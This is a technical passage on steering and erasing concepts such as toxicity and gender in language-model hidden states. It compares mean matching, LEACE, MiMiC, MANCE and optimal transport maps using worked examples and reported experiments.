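An edit that uses the class label can make the class easier to recover. Suppose toxic texts have the values 0 and 1 equally often, while a quarter of the non-toxic texts have 0 and the rest have 1. The means differ by 0.25, and the best guess from the value is right 62.5% of the time. Moving each class halfway toward the other's mean puts the toxic states at 0.125 and 1.125 and the non-toxic ones at −0.125 and 0.875. The means are now equal, but anyone who sees the exact value can identify the class every time.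 EleutherAI observed this effect in preliminary experiments, where new networks trained on data edited this way often recovered the concept better than networks trained on the original data. LEACE can't add information about the class, because it never uses the label when it edits a state.

Among edits that equalise the means, a shorter one seems to do less harm. *LEACE* reports an experiment that erased part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, at every layer of several language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, erasure with LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. SAL, an older method that also equalises the means but doesn't adjust for correlations between features, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 of a model that uses only the overall frequency of each token. Erasing random directions left the loss at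 0.69. Some of the damage is inevitable because parts of speech help to predict words, but that doesn't explain the gap between the two methods. This supports premise 2 for edits that meet the same requirement, but it doesn't show which requirement to choose.

Requiring only equal means can also be far too weak. *Kernelized Activation Steering* points out that the difference of means contains no signal if two distributions share a mean but differ in other ways. For example, if all source states are at 0 and the target states are split evenly between −3 and 3, both means are 0, so the smallest edit that meets the requirement changes nothing, even though no source state resembles a target state.

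### Equal means and covariances

Singh and colleagues also derive an edit that gives the source states the target's covariance as well as its mean. They call it MiMiC, short for Minimally Modified Counterfactuals. With $\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_T$ for the covariance matrices of the two classes, it is

$$f(h) = m_T + A(h - m_S), \qquad A = \Sigma_S^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_S^{1/2}\,\Sigma_T\,\Sigma_S^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_S^{-1/2}.$$

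The matrix $A$ is symmetric and has only positive eigenvalues if both covariances are invertible, so $f$ is the gradient of a convex function. If both classes are Gaussian, their means and covariances determine their whole distributions, and MiMiC is the optimal transport map from one to the other.

Suppose both means are zero, the source covariance is $\mathrm{diag}(1, 4)$ and the target covariance is $\mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$. Steering with the difference of means changes nothing. MiMiC doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. The average squared displacement is $(2-1)^2 \cdot 1 + (\tfrac12 - 1)^2 \cdot 4 = 2$.

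Swapping the two coordinates also produces the target covariance, but its mean squared displacement is 10. Singh and colleagues state in an appendix that the covariance requirement alone determines the matrix, which would make minimizing displacement irrelevant. The swap is a counterexample. Their formula is still correct, but it follows from the covariance requirement only when displacement is also minimized.

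Hidden states need not be Gaussian. For any edit that turns source states $X$ into states $Y$ with the target's mean and covariance, the average squared displacement is

$$\|m_T - m_S\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_S + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_T - 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y).$$

Only the last term depends on how the edit pairs old states with new ones. The covariances of the two clouds limit how large it can be, which gives a lower bound on the cost:

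$$G^2 = \|m_T-m_S\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\Big(\Sigma_S + \Sigma_T - 2\big(\Sigma_S^{1/2}\,\Sigma_T\,\Sigma_S^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

*On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors* (2023) traces the bound to Dowson and Landau and to later work by Gelbrich, after whom it is often named. MiMiC moves representations by a mean squared distance of exactly $G^2$. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) notes that this is therefore the smallest mean squared distance that can match the mean and covariance, for any source distribution with finite second moments, Gaussian or not.

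MiMiC may still fail to produce the target distribution. According to *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021), full transport attains Gelbrich's bound if the source can be turned into the target by a map of MiMiC's form, which is a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues followed by a shift. Two Gaussians meet this condition, and two non-Gaussian distributions of the same shape can too. If the condition fails and both covariances are invertible, full transport moves the states by a larger mean squared distance than MiMiC does.

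In the sorting example from the previous section, the toxic and non-toxic values both have a variance of 14/3, so MiMiC makes the same edit as plain steering and subtracts 4 from each toxic value. The edited values have the same mean and variance as the non-toxic values, but none of them equals any of the non-toxic values.

Belrose and colleagues tested whether image classifiers respond to differences that remain once two classes have equal means and covariances. They edited the input images instead of the hidden states, using the Gaussian map to give pictures of one class, such as aeroplanes, the mean and covariance of another. Early in training, networks largely classified the edited pictures as members of the target class. Later in training, they became sensitive to higher-order statistics, which the map doesn't match. If the later layers of a trained language model behave similarly, equal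 means and covariances won't be enough to make those layers process toxic states as non-toxic ones. The experiment doesn't establish this, though, because hidden states may have a simpler structure than the pixels of an image.

### The whole distribution

Matching the whole distribution includes matching the mean and covariance, and matching the covariance as well as the mean includes matching the mean alone. The least costs for steering therefore come in a fixed order:

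$$\|m_T - m_S\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 \;\le\; W_2^2,$$

where $W_2^2$ is the least cost of full transport with squared Euclidean distance. In the sorting example, the costs are 16, 16 and 18. For the two Gaussians with swapped variances, they are 0, 2 and 2. The order concerns the least edit under each requirement. A badly chosen edit can cost more than full transport and still match only the means.

If the whole distributions match exactly, no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish the edited source states from the target states. This matters to a researcher who wants to hide an attribute from later layers, because those layers are nonlinear. *LEACE* conjectures that preventing every nonlinear classifier from recovering a concept, without destroying other information, is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the states could contain the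 concept in encrypted form.

Newer erasure methods only approximate the goal. MANCE, a method by Avitan and colleagues, trains a small neural network to predict the concept from the hidden states, then uses the network's gradient to find the direction in which to move each state. For each state, it finds the nearest unedited states from natural inputs, estimates the main directions in which these neighbours vary, and keeps only the part of the gradient along those directions. It limits each step to a fraction of the average distance to the neighbours. It also retrains the network every eight rounds, because removing the easiest signal can expose another.

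The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE to equalise the means, then removes the largest differences between the class covariances, and then starts the loop. Avitan and colleagues evaluated the family in 119 settings, covering 13 language models with three concepts and image embeddings with 40 facial attributes. Under the same limits on the accuracy lost for other concepts, a nonlinear probe recovered less of the target concept after MANCE++ than after the strongest earlier method. This is evidence that usable information about a concept remains after the means and covariances are equalised.

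The most relevant comparison for premise 2 is between MANCE, which restricts the directions in which a state can move, and matched updates without that restriction. MANCE gave a better trade-off between removing the target concept and preserving the others. Avitan and colleagues conclude that edits should stay close to where natural states lie. This condition applies to each state and doesn't require matching two distributions. It also gives a reason to care about the direction of a move, regardless of its length.

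An exact match also removes differences in subject matter, as with the comments about politics and cooking. That is fine if the goal is to hide a person's gender, but bad if the goal is to change only the tone.

### Singh and colleagues' experiments

In 2024, Singh and colleagues compared several of these requirements on the same tasks. Their first task used Bios, a dataset of short web biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. They computed one hidden state per biography with BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2, then trained a logistic regression to predict the profession. For each profession, they calculated the difference between women and men in how often the classifier identified it correctly. They measured bias as the root mean square of these 28 differences.

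The steering edits moved the states of men's biographies towards those of women's. Because a program might not be given a person's gender, a small neural network predicted it from the hidden state with 96.8% accuracy. The table gives the bias after each edit, with the accuracy of the profession classifier in brackets.

| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 (79.9%) | 0.168 (67.6%) | 0.143 (78.6%) |
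| LEACE | 0.137 (79.7%) | 0.093 (67.0%) | 0.133 (79.5%) |
| Equal means | 0.141 (79.7%) | 0.094 (67.0%) | 0.139 (79.7%) |
| Equal means and covariances | 0.093 (78.5%) | 0.070 (66.0%) | 0.085 (78.3%) |

LEACE and mean matching move the states differently, but both equalise the means, and their results are almost the same for all three models. Matching the covariances reduces the bias considerably further, but lowers accuracy by one to one and a half percentage points compared with mean matching. In this task, the choice of requirement mattered much more than the choice of edit used to satisfy it.

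The modest effect of equal means on BERT fits an earlier result in *LEACE*, also for biographies. Erasing gender reduced the bias from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the profession classifier on the edited states raised it to 0.158. One likely reason is that the bias measure compares women and men within each profession. Equal means over all biographies don't imply equal means among surgeons, for example, so differences between women and men there can still affect a refitted classifier's predictions.

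Singh and colleagues also tested a method by Xian and colleagues that adjusts a trained classifier by approximately minimising a transport cost. For BERT, it reduced the bias only to 0.146 and lowered the accuracy to 74.2%. It was the only transport-based method they found practical for this dataset, so the experiment shows little about what exactly matching the distributions of hidden states would have achieved.

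Matching the covariances also has an effect on which biographies are close to each other. For two independent states $a$ and $b$, the expected squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\|a-b\|^2 = \|m_a-m_b\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_a + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_b.$$

After MiMiC, the men's and women's states have the same mean and covariance, so two men's biographies are on average as far apart as a man's and a woman's. Because this is only an average, biographies could still cluster by gender at short range. Singh and colleagues therefore looked at the 128 nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 biographies. After MiMiC, about 52% of the neighbours had the same gender as the biography, roughly the level expected by chance. Matching only the means was less effective.

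The stricter requirement didn't always help. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues predicted the sentiment of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They varied how strongly dialect and sentiment were associated in the data, and moved the Standard American English states towards the African-American English ones. Matching the means removed the link between this association and the classifier's bias, and adding the covariances brought no clear gain. Accuracy after the edit was 75.1% when the data had no association, but only 63.5% when 95% of the African-American English tweets were positive. When the concept and the task are so closely associated, an edit can hardly remove the concept without hurting performance on the task.

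Their last experiment aimed to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They fitted the edits on the last token of labelled online comments, but applied them to the final hidden state at every step of generation. The model wrote 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 prompts, and an automatic classifier rated their toxicity. The highest score among the 25, averaged over prompts, fell from 0.39 to 0.33 with equal means and to 0.29 with equal means and covariances. The share of prompts for which the classifier judged any continuation toxic fell from 25% to 16% and 9%, respectively.

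The text also became less natural. Its perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with equal means and to 30.7 with equal covariances as well. The gain from the stricter requirement therefore came with a further loss of naturalness, and the experiment can't show whether stronger plain steering would have achieved the same trade-off. DExperts, a method that requires extra training, did better on both measures, with a toxicity of 0.21 and a perplexity of 27.2.

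In the toxicity experiment, the program edited only states that were closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. The map was designed to move a whole distribution, so applying it to only some states no longer gives exactly the result the theory guarantees. In the example with means 0 and 3, adding 3 only to toxic states below 1.5 raises the toxic mean to 2.8 instead of 3. It also moves a state at 1.49 to 4.49 but leaves one at 1.51 unchanged.

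### Choosing the requirement

Singh and colleagues' results give a reason to match more than the means when the goal is fairness across groups. That goal concerns distributions because it compares how a classifier treats many women and many men. Hiding an attribute from a classifier trained on many edited states also concerns distributions.

The case for transport is less clear when the goal is to steer a language model's text. A model computes each answer without access to the states that other prompts would produce. If each answer should be non-toxic and otherwise unchanged, a condition on where each state ends up expresses that aim better than a condition on the distribution of states. Transport can help indirectly by moving states to where those of non-toxic texts lie. But MANCE's local restriction also keeps states near natural ones, and projection onto a region well inside the non-toxic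 side might do so too.

A defender of premise 1 could reply that the edited states may be undesirable as a group even if each one is acceptable. If an edit sent every insult to the same polite state, each answer would be harmless, but the model would lose much of the variety in its writing. Matching the whole distribution preserves the variety of the non-toxic texts, although it doesn't ensure that each insult becomes a polite text about the same subject.

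## Many matchings fit the same two distributions

Infinitely many matchings give the toxic states exactly the non-toxic distribution. They differ in which non-toxic state each toxic one becomes and in what they do to the content of each text. Premise 2 selects the matching that moves the states least.

### One edited population, many edits

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, the first for how polite a comment is and the second for how strongly it agrees with the post it answers. Toxic states follow $N(0, I)$, the normal distribution with mean zero and independent coordinates of variance 1. Non-toxic states follow $N((3,0), I)$, so non-toxic comments are more polite on average but no more likely to agree.

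The toxic cloud is perfectly round, so rotating it about its centre doesn't change its distribution. A program can therefore rotate the cloud by any angle, add $(3,0)$, and get exactly the non-toxic distribution. If the angle is $\theta$, the average squared displacement is $9 + 4(1-\cos\theta)$.

| Edit | Average squared displacement | New position of the state (0, 2) | Correlation of old and new agreement |
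|---|---|---|---|
| Add (3, 0) | 9 | (3, 2) | 1 |
| Quarter turn, then add (3, 0) | 13 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Half turn, then add (3, 0) | 17 | (3, −2) | −1 |
| Draw a non-toxic state at random | 13 | random | 0 |

The half turn makes the comments more polite on average but reverses every stance. The quarter turn and the random draw have the same transport cost but do different damage. After the quarter turn, the first coordinate still contains the old level of agreement, so a program could undo the edit, whereas the random draw destroys that information.

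No test that uses only the edited states can distinguish these four edits. They all give the same mean, the same covariance, the same accuracy for any probe, and the same average score from any classifier applied to one edited state at a time. To distinguish them, a test has to compare the edited states with the originals. Question-answering benchmarks do this indirectly, because a model that has lost the content of a question will usually get it wrong. Toxicity scores mostly don't, because a polite answer to the wrong question scores well.

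This freedom also exists when the clouds aren't round. *On the nonconvexity of some push-forward constraints and its consequences* (De Lara, Deronzier and colleagues, 2024) proves that uncountably many maps carry the source to the target whenever no single source state has positive probability and the target is more than a single point. The construction spreads the source evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and moves every point forward by a fixed amount, wrapping around at 1. It then sends the interval to the target, so each amount gives a different map.

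They also prove that, for a target with finite second moments, the set of transport maps is never convex when it has more than one member. Averaging two different maps reduces the average squared length of the edited states, so the result no longer has the target distribution. In the example, averaging the plain shift with the half turn sends every state to $(3,0)$. So researchers who disagree about the matching can't compromise by averaging their edits.

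The same problem arises in medicine. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, imagines a randomised trial in which health averages about 7.8 at a dose of 4 and 9.7 at a dose of 6, with a standard deviation of 1 at both. In one model, patients keep their rank when the dose changes, and in another, the ranks reverse. For a patient who scores one point above average at the lower dose, the higher dose would add 1.9 points under the first model and subtract 0.07 under the second. Both models predict the same trial results, so the trial can't show which is correct. The choice can matter in practice because an auditor who is free to pick the matching may be able to make a classifier look fair.

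### When the cheapest matching is not unique

More than one matching can minimise the cost. For example, if two source states are at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and two target states are at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, every source state is at distance 1 from every target state, so both pairings have an average squared displacement of 1. *Computational Optimal Transport* uses the corners of a square in this way to show that an assignment problem can have two optimal solutions.

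Any mixture of the two pairings is optimal too. *Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2023) notes that mixtures of tied solutions are always optimal, but that entropic regularisation makes the solution unique. In the square, the regularised solution splits each source state evenly between the two targets, however weak the regularisation. Barycentric projection then sends both source states to $(0.5, 0.5)$, where there is no target state. A unique answer from a solver therefore doesn't show that only one matching is optimal.

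The ground cost can also create ties. Suppose the source is uniform on $[0,1]$, the target is uniform on $[1,2]$, and the cost is distance, as in Monge's original problem. Shifting every state by 1 has an average cost of 1. Reflecting the states, so that $x$ goes to $2-x$, moves 0 to 2 and leaves 1 in place, but the average cost is still 1. Every matching, even a random one, has this average cost because no state moves left, so the average distance equals the difference between the means. Squared distance breaks the tie, since the shift still costs 1 on average but the reflection costs 4/3.

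In *Five lectures on optimal transportation*, McCann and Guillen (2010) attribute the difficulty to the distance not being a strictly convex function of the move. According to *Limit Laws for Empirical Optimal Solutions in Stochastic Linear Programs* (2020), unique solutions are unusual when this distance is minimized on the line.

The optimal matching is unique if the source has a density and the cost is a strictly convex function of the displacement, as squared distance is. *Introduction to Optimal Transport Theory* (2010) proves this for all such costs. For finite samples, *Computing Barycentres of Measures for Generic Transport Costs* (2025) gives a condition on the cost, met by squared Euclidean distance, under which almost every placement of the points has a unique solution. With squared distance, two matchings can tie only if the points' coordinates satisfy a polynomial equation exactly,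 which has probability zero for points drawn from a density.

Near-ties are still possible. If we move the target state at $(1,0)$ to $(0.99, 0)$, the optimal matching sends $(0,0)$ there. If we move it to $(1.01, 0)$, the optimal matching sends $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$. Moving one target state by 0.02 thus changes the destination of $(0,0)$ by about 1.4, even though the two pairings differ in average cost by only 0.01. A researcher relying on individual destinations should refit the matching on new samples and check whether they stay roughly the same.

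### Three ways to preserve order

In one dimension, the optimal map keeps the states in order, which is part of its appeal, but in several dimensions there is no single order to keep. De Lara and Ganassali compare three maps that all match percentiles in one dimension but usually differ in higher dimensions.

A transport map is cyclically monotone if no group of states can reduce its total squared displacement by exchanging destinations. Such a map is optimal whenever both distributions have finite second moments. If the source has a density, there is only one such map.

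The quantile-preserving map generalises the percentile. De Lara and Ganassali motivate it with two applicants to a PhD programme whose universities grade differently. A fair comparison would look at each applicant's rank within their own university. Defining ranks in several dimensions requires a reference distribution $\rho$, such as one spread over a ball. The optimal map from a class to $\rho$ gives each state a position in $\rho$, which serves as its quantile. In the ball, for example, a position near the centre means that the state is typical of its class. The quantile-preserving map sends each source state to the target state with the same position:

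$$T = T_{\rho\to\nu}\circ T_{\rho\to\mu}^{-1},$$

where $T_{\rho\to\mu}$ and $T_{\rho\to\nu}$ are the optimal maps from the reference to the source and to the target. If all three distributions have densities, this map is unique for a given $\rho$, but another $\rho$ generally gives another map.

The Knothe–Rosenblatt map matches two distributions one coordinate at a time, in a fixed order. It first matches the percentiles of the first coordinate alone. Then, for source states with a given first coordinate and target states with the matching first coordinate, it matches the percentiles of the second coordinate. It continues this way to the last coordinate. Each coordinate's new value therefore depends only on the old values of that coordinate and the ones before it. If the earlier coordinates are held fixed, the new value never falls as that coordinate's old value rises. If both distributions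 have densities, only one transport map has these properties for a given order of the coordinates.

Suppose the source is $N(0,I)$ and the target is normal with mean zero, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The optimal map and the Knothe–Rosenblatt map multiply each state by these two matrices, respectively:

$$B^{1/2} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.949 & 0.316\\ 0.316 & 0.949\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

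The table adds the reverse order of coordinates and two choices of reference for the quantile-preserving map.

| Map | Destination of (1, 0) | Average squared displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | (0.949, 0.316) | 0.205 |
| Quantile-preserving, reference $N(0, I)$ | (0.949, 0.316) | 0.205 |
| Quantile-preserving, reference with independent coordinates of variance 4 and 1 | (0.978, 0.419) | 0.228 |
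| Knothe–Rosenblatt, first coordinate first | (1, 0.6) | 0.4 |
| Knothe–Rosenblatt, second coordinate first | (0.8, 0) | 0.4 |

If the first coordinate is a text's topic and the second is its tone, the Knothe–Rosenblatt map that starts with the topic leaves every topic unchanged and adjusts only the tone. The optimal map has about half the transport cost because it spreads the change over both coordinates. For example, it sends a text at $(0,1)$ to $(0.316, 0.949)$, which changes the topic more than the tone. A researcher who wants to preserve the topic should therefore choose the Knothe–Rosenblatt map, even though it moves the states further.

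That map is also close to minimal under a different cost, which weights the squared change in coordinate $i$ by $\varepsilon^i$ for a small $\varepsilon$. De Lara and Ganassali cite a result by Carlier, Galichon and Santambrogio that the optimal map for this cost approaches the Knothe–Rosenblatt map as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. So someone has to decide how much a change in each coordinate counts before "least movement" can single out a map.

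De Lara and Ganassali also prove that, for distributions with densities, the optimal map and the Knothe–Rosenblatt map agree only if the map acts on each coordinate separately and is non-decreasing in each. The proof idea is to compare the two maps' matrices of derivatives. The optimal map's matrix is symmetric because the map is the gradient of a function, and the Knothe–Rosenblatt map's matrix is triangular because no output coordinate depends on later input coordinates. If the maps agree, their matrix is both symmetric and triangular, so it is diagonal. The maps agree, for instance, when the coordinates are independent within each class.

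*Steering by Influence* describes the steering maps of Rodríguez and colleagues as having this coordinatewise form. Such a map is both the optimal map and the Knothe–Rosenblatt map to the distribution it produces, but it can't change how strongly the coordinates are correlated. In the example, each coordinate already has the target's mean and variance, so the map leaves every state in place and the correlation stays at 0 instead of rising to 0.6.

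### Path dependence with three classes

Most steering involves two classes, but a developer who controls style may want to switch between several. Suppose that the hidden states of plain, formal and humorous texts all have normal distributions with mean zero. Their covariance matrices are

$$I, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6\\ 0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

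The developer fits an optimal map between each pair of styles. The direct map from plain to humorous sends $(1,0)$ to $(0.949, 0.316)$. The route through the formal style sends it first to $(2,0)$ and then to $(0.978, 0.419)$. Both routes produce exactly the humorous distribution, but they send the same text to different points.

This happens because doing one optimal map after another doesn't always give an optimal map. The detour multiplies each state by

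$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.978 & 0.210\\ 0.419 & 0.908\end{pmatrix},$$

which isn't symmetric, so it isn't the gradient of any function. Using the optimal map to return from the humorous style to the plain one then takes the state to $(0.994, 0.110)$ rather than back to $(1,0)$. Each round trip turns the plain cloud by about 6.3 degrees. After 14 rounds, the cloud has made almost a quarter turn, as in the table at the start of this section, although every step was the least movement between two styles.

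De Lara and Ganassali call the missing property path independence, and credit Dance and Bloem-Reddy's *Counterfactual Cocycles* (2024) with first pointing out that maps implied by a structural causal model must have it. Between distributions with densities, the optimal map from a class to itself changes nothing, and the optimal map from one class to another is the inverse of the map back. Path dependence therefore requires at least three classes. Even with three or more, it doesn't arise if the classes differ only by a shift, or if all the maps are non-decreasing and act on each coordinate separately.

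Knothe–Rosenblatt maps are path-independent if the order of the coordinates stays fixed, and quantile-preserving maps are if the reference stays fixed. A developer can therefore make edits between several styles consistent by routing them all through one reference distribution, but the choice of reference affects where texts end up. If the formal style is the reference, the edit from plain to humorous goes through formal, and its average squared displacement is 0.228 instead of 0.205. When optimal maps are path-dependent, any consistent set of maps must move representations more than necessary between at least one pair of classes.

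### Is least movement more than a convention?

*Plugin Estimation of Smooth Optimal Transport Maps* (Manole, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) calls optimal maps "natural choices" for transforming one distribution into another "when no other canonical choice is available". The paper is about estimating these maps from samples, and it follows the remark with a list of applications, not an argument. But there are good arguments for this view.

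One reason to prefer the optimal map is that it requires fewer arbitrary choices than other maps. The Knothe–Rosenblatt map needs an order for the coordinates, and the thousands of coordinates in a hidden state have no obvious order. The quantile-preserving map needs a reference distribution. With squared Euclidean distance, the optimal map needs neither, and if we rotate both distributions together, the map rotates with them.

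The optimal map also preserves content perfectly when some coordinates encode the concept and the others are independent of them and have the same distribution in both classes. The map then changes only the concept's coordinates, because changing the others would move the states farther without bringing their distribution closer to the target.

In real data, however, content is rarely independent of the concept, and the optimal map may fail to preserve that content. With both distributions fixed, minimising movement means maximising the covariance between old and new values, summed over all coordinates. The coordinates that vary most contribute most to this sum, whether or not they matter to the reader.

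For example, let the first coordinate be the topic, with 1 for parking and −1 for cooking, and let the second be the length, with 3 for long texts and −3 for short ones. The toxic texts are a long one about parking, at $(1,3)$, and a short one about cooking, at $(-1,-3)$. The non-toxic texts are a short one about parking, at $(1,-3)$, and a long one about cooking, at $(-1,3)$. Pairing the texts by topic gives an average squared displacement of 36, while pairing them by length gives 4, so the optimal map preserves each text's length and changes its topic. This is not a mistake by the standards of transport theory, which takes the cost function as given.

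Least movement is more than a convention if there is reason to think that a text's true counterpart is nearby. Suppose that each toxic text has a true non-toxic counterpart, and that changing the concept shifts every state by the same vector plus an individual deviation of length at most $\delta$. Exchanging partners among the texts then changes the total squared displacement by at least

$$\sum_i d_i\,(d_i - 2\delta),$$

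where $d_i$ is the distance between text $i$ and the text whose partner it receives. If any two source states are more than $2\delta$ apart, every exchange raises the cost, so the optimal matching recovers all the true pairs.

This condition also makes plain steering accurate. Adding the difference of means puts each state within $2\delta$ of its true counterpart, which is less than the distance between any two source states. Transport would help most where the concept changes different texts in very different ways, but this guarantee doesn't apply in those cases.

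Paired data could show whether the matching is right in such cases. Abdullaev and colleagues, who use transport to match clusters of unpaired states, compare their method with an earlier one that requires pairs, such as a truthful and an untruthful answer to the same question. A researcher could hide the pairing of such answers, compute the optimal matching of their hidden states, and count how many original pairs it recovers. A random matching recovers one pair on average, however many there are. If the optimal matching recovered most of them, that would be good evidence for premise 2 for that model, layer and concept. If it recovered only a few, it would be one matching among many, with no particular reason to think it preserves content. Toxicity has no agreed pairs, so support for the premise would have to come from concepts that do.

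## Which distance counts as small

Premise 3 measures an edit by its average squared Euclidean distance, so a step of a given length costs the same in every direction. To change these prices, a researcher can choose a symmetric matrix $M$ with positive eigenvalues and let a move by the vector $v$ cost

$$\|v\|_M^2 = v^\top M v.$$

Setting $M = I$ gives squared Euclidean distance. Other choices of $M$ can change which matching is optimal. In the example with texts about parking and cooking, pairing the texts by length had a transport cost of 4, and pairing them by topic had a cost of 36. If a change of topic counts ten times as much, the costs become 40 and 36, and the optimal map preserves each text's topic instead of its length.

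### Edits that survive a change of distance

When the edit only has to make the means equal, neither plain steering nor LEACE depends on $M$. For plain steering, the same proof covers every norm, because all norms are convex. This includes norms that can't be defined by a matrix, such as the largest change in any one coordinate. Under some norms, other edits are equally small. For example, if the mean must shift by $(1,0)$ and only the largest coordinate change counts, half of the states can move by $(1, 0.5)$ and the other half by $(1, -0.5)$. The largest change is then 1 for every state, the same as with plain steering.

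For erasure, the theorem in *LEACE* allows an $M$ under which movement in some directions counts as zero distance, but it doesn't cover norms that don't come from an inner product. For a concept with only two values, a short argument extends the result to those norms. LEACE then moves each state by some multiple of $\Delta$, and any other affine erasure differs from it by an extra movement uncorrelated with that multiple. Because LEACE's moves all lie along one line, the slope of the squared norm at each move is proportional to the multiple, so the extra movement has no first-order effect on the average squared norm. Since the squared norm is convex, the extra movement can't reduce that average at all. With three or more values, the moves may not all lie along one line, and this argument fails.

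Maps that act on each coordinate separately, like those of Rodríguez and colleagues, remain optimal under a diagonal $M$, which only changes the weight of each coordinate. They also remain optimal if another convex function of distance replaces squared distance within each coordinate because, as *Steering by Influence* notes, the optimal coupling on a line preserves the order of the states for every such function.

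The smallest move that takes a state to a classifier's boundary depends on $M$, the matrix that defines the distance. For a linear classifier with score $w^\top h + b$, this move is along $M^{-1}w$ rather than $w$. If $w = (1,1)$ and $M$ weights squared changes in the second coordinate four times as heavily as in the first, the move is along $(1, 0.25)$.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains why the two cases differ. A difference of means is a displacement, whereas a classifier's weights define a function that gives each state a score. If a change of coordinates multiplies every state by an invertible matrix $C$, a displacement $v$ becomes $Cv$, but the weights $w$ must become $C^{-\top}w$ to give the same scores. Programs store both as lists of numbers of the same length, but turning the weights into a direction of movement requires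 an inner product, and so a choice of $M$.

### The optimal map for a weighted cost

Matching the whole distribution also depends on $M$. The weighted cost is a Euclidean cost in stretched coordinates:

$$(x-y)^\top M (x-y) = \|M^{1/2}x - M^{1/2}y\|^2.$$

A program can therefore multiply all states by $M^{1/2}$, compute the ordinary optimal map, and multiply the results by $M^{-1/2}$. Under Brenier's conditions, this gives

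$$T_M(x) = M^{-1}\nabla\psi(x)$$

for some convex function $\psi$. A linear edit $x \mapsto Ax + b$ with an invertible $A$ is the least movement to the distribution it produces exactly when $MA$ is symmetric and has only positive eigenvalues. Plain steering has $A = I$, so it passes for every $M$. MiMiC, which matches means and covariances, has a symmetric $A$, but $MA$ is symmetric only if the two matrices commute.

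This freedom can make a rival map look minimal. The Knothe–Rosenblatt map, which matches coordinates one after another in a fixed order, had the matrix $L$ in the earlier Gaussian example. It isn't symmetric, so the map isn't optimal for Euclidean distance. But it is optimal for this $M$:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & -3\\ -3 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad ML = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & -3\\ -3 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 8.2 & -2.4\\ -2.4 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

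A linear map is optimal for some $M$ exactly when its matrix has a full set of real eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. Requiring least movement therefore rules out some edits whatever the distance, including the half turn that made comments polite but reversed their stance, which has negative eigenvalues. Whether a map that meets the condition is optimal depends on the choice of $M$.

### Increasingly unequal weights

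With a diagonal $M$, the Knothe–Rosenblatt map appears only as a limit of optimal maps. In *From Knothe's transport to Brenier's map and a continuation method*, Carlier, Galichon and Santambrogio (2008) prove that the optimal map approaches it as each coordinate's weight becomes negligible compared with the preceding coordinate's weight.

When two coordinates have weights 1 and $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is tiny, almost the whole cost comes from the first coordinate, so a nearly optimal coupling has to match that coordinate by percentile. Couplings that do this differ in cost only through the second coordinate. The one with the lowest cost matches the second coordinate by percentile among states that share a first coordinate, which is the definition of the Knothe–Rosenblatt map.

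Carlier and colleagues also give a formula for Gaussians. Applied to the earlier example, with a standard normal source and a target correlation of 0.6, it gives these destinations:

| Weight of the second coordinate relative to the first | Destination of (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | (1, 0.6) |
| 0.1 | (0.998, 0.555) |
| 1 (Euclidean) | (0.949, 0.316) |
| 10 | (0.832, 0.055) |
| Very large | (0.8, 0) |

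The first and last rows are the Knothe–Rosenblatt maps for the two orders of the coordinates. The Euclidean map lies on a continuous path between them. *From Knothe's Rearrangement to Brenier's Optimal Transport Map* (Bonnotte, 2012) proves that this path is smooth for smooth distributions on a torus.

The limit can fail if many target states share a value of a heavily weighted coordinate. In a counterexample by Carlier and colleagues, the source fills the upper left and lower right quarters of a square, and the target is the horizontal line through the middle. The optimal map moves every state vertically onto the line, whatever the weights. The Knothe–Rosenblatt map that starts with the vertical coordinate instead stretches each quarter over the whole line. For a finite target sample, the limit holds if no two points share a value of the most heavily weighted coordinate.

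### Does the model use Euclidean distance?

A language model scores each token by the inner product of its final hidden state with a vector for that token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that multiplying the token vectors by an invertible matrix $A$ and the hidden states by $A^{-\top}$ leaves every probability unchanged. For example, multiplying the first coordinate of every final state by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every token vector by 10 would not change the model's text, but it would make squared distances between the states along that coordinate 100 times as large. Two models with identical behaviour can therefore have different optimal maps, although plain steering and LEACE would still make equivalent edits in both.

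Yao and colleagues describe a similar freedom inside attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens. Attention depends on inner products between vectors called queries and keys, so doubling all queries and halving all keys leaves the output unchanged. The length of an edit to a query therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Much steering takes place in the residual stream, the running hidden state that each layer reads and adds to. The rescaling doesn't affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to reject Euclidean distance there.

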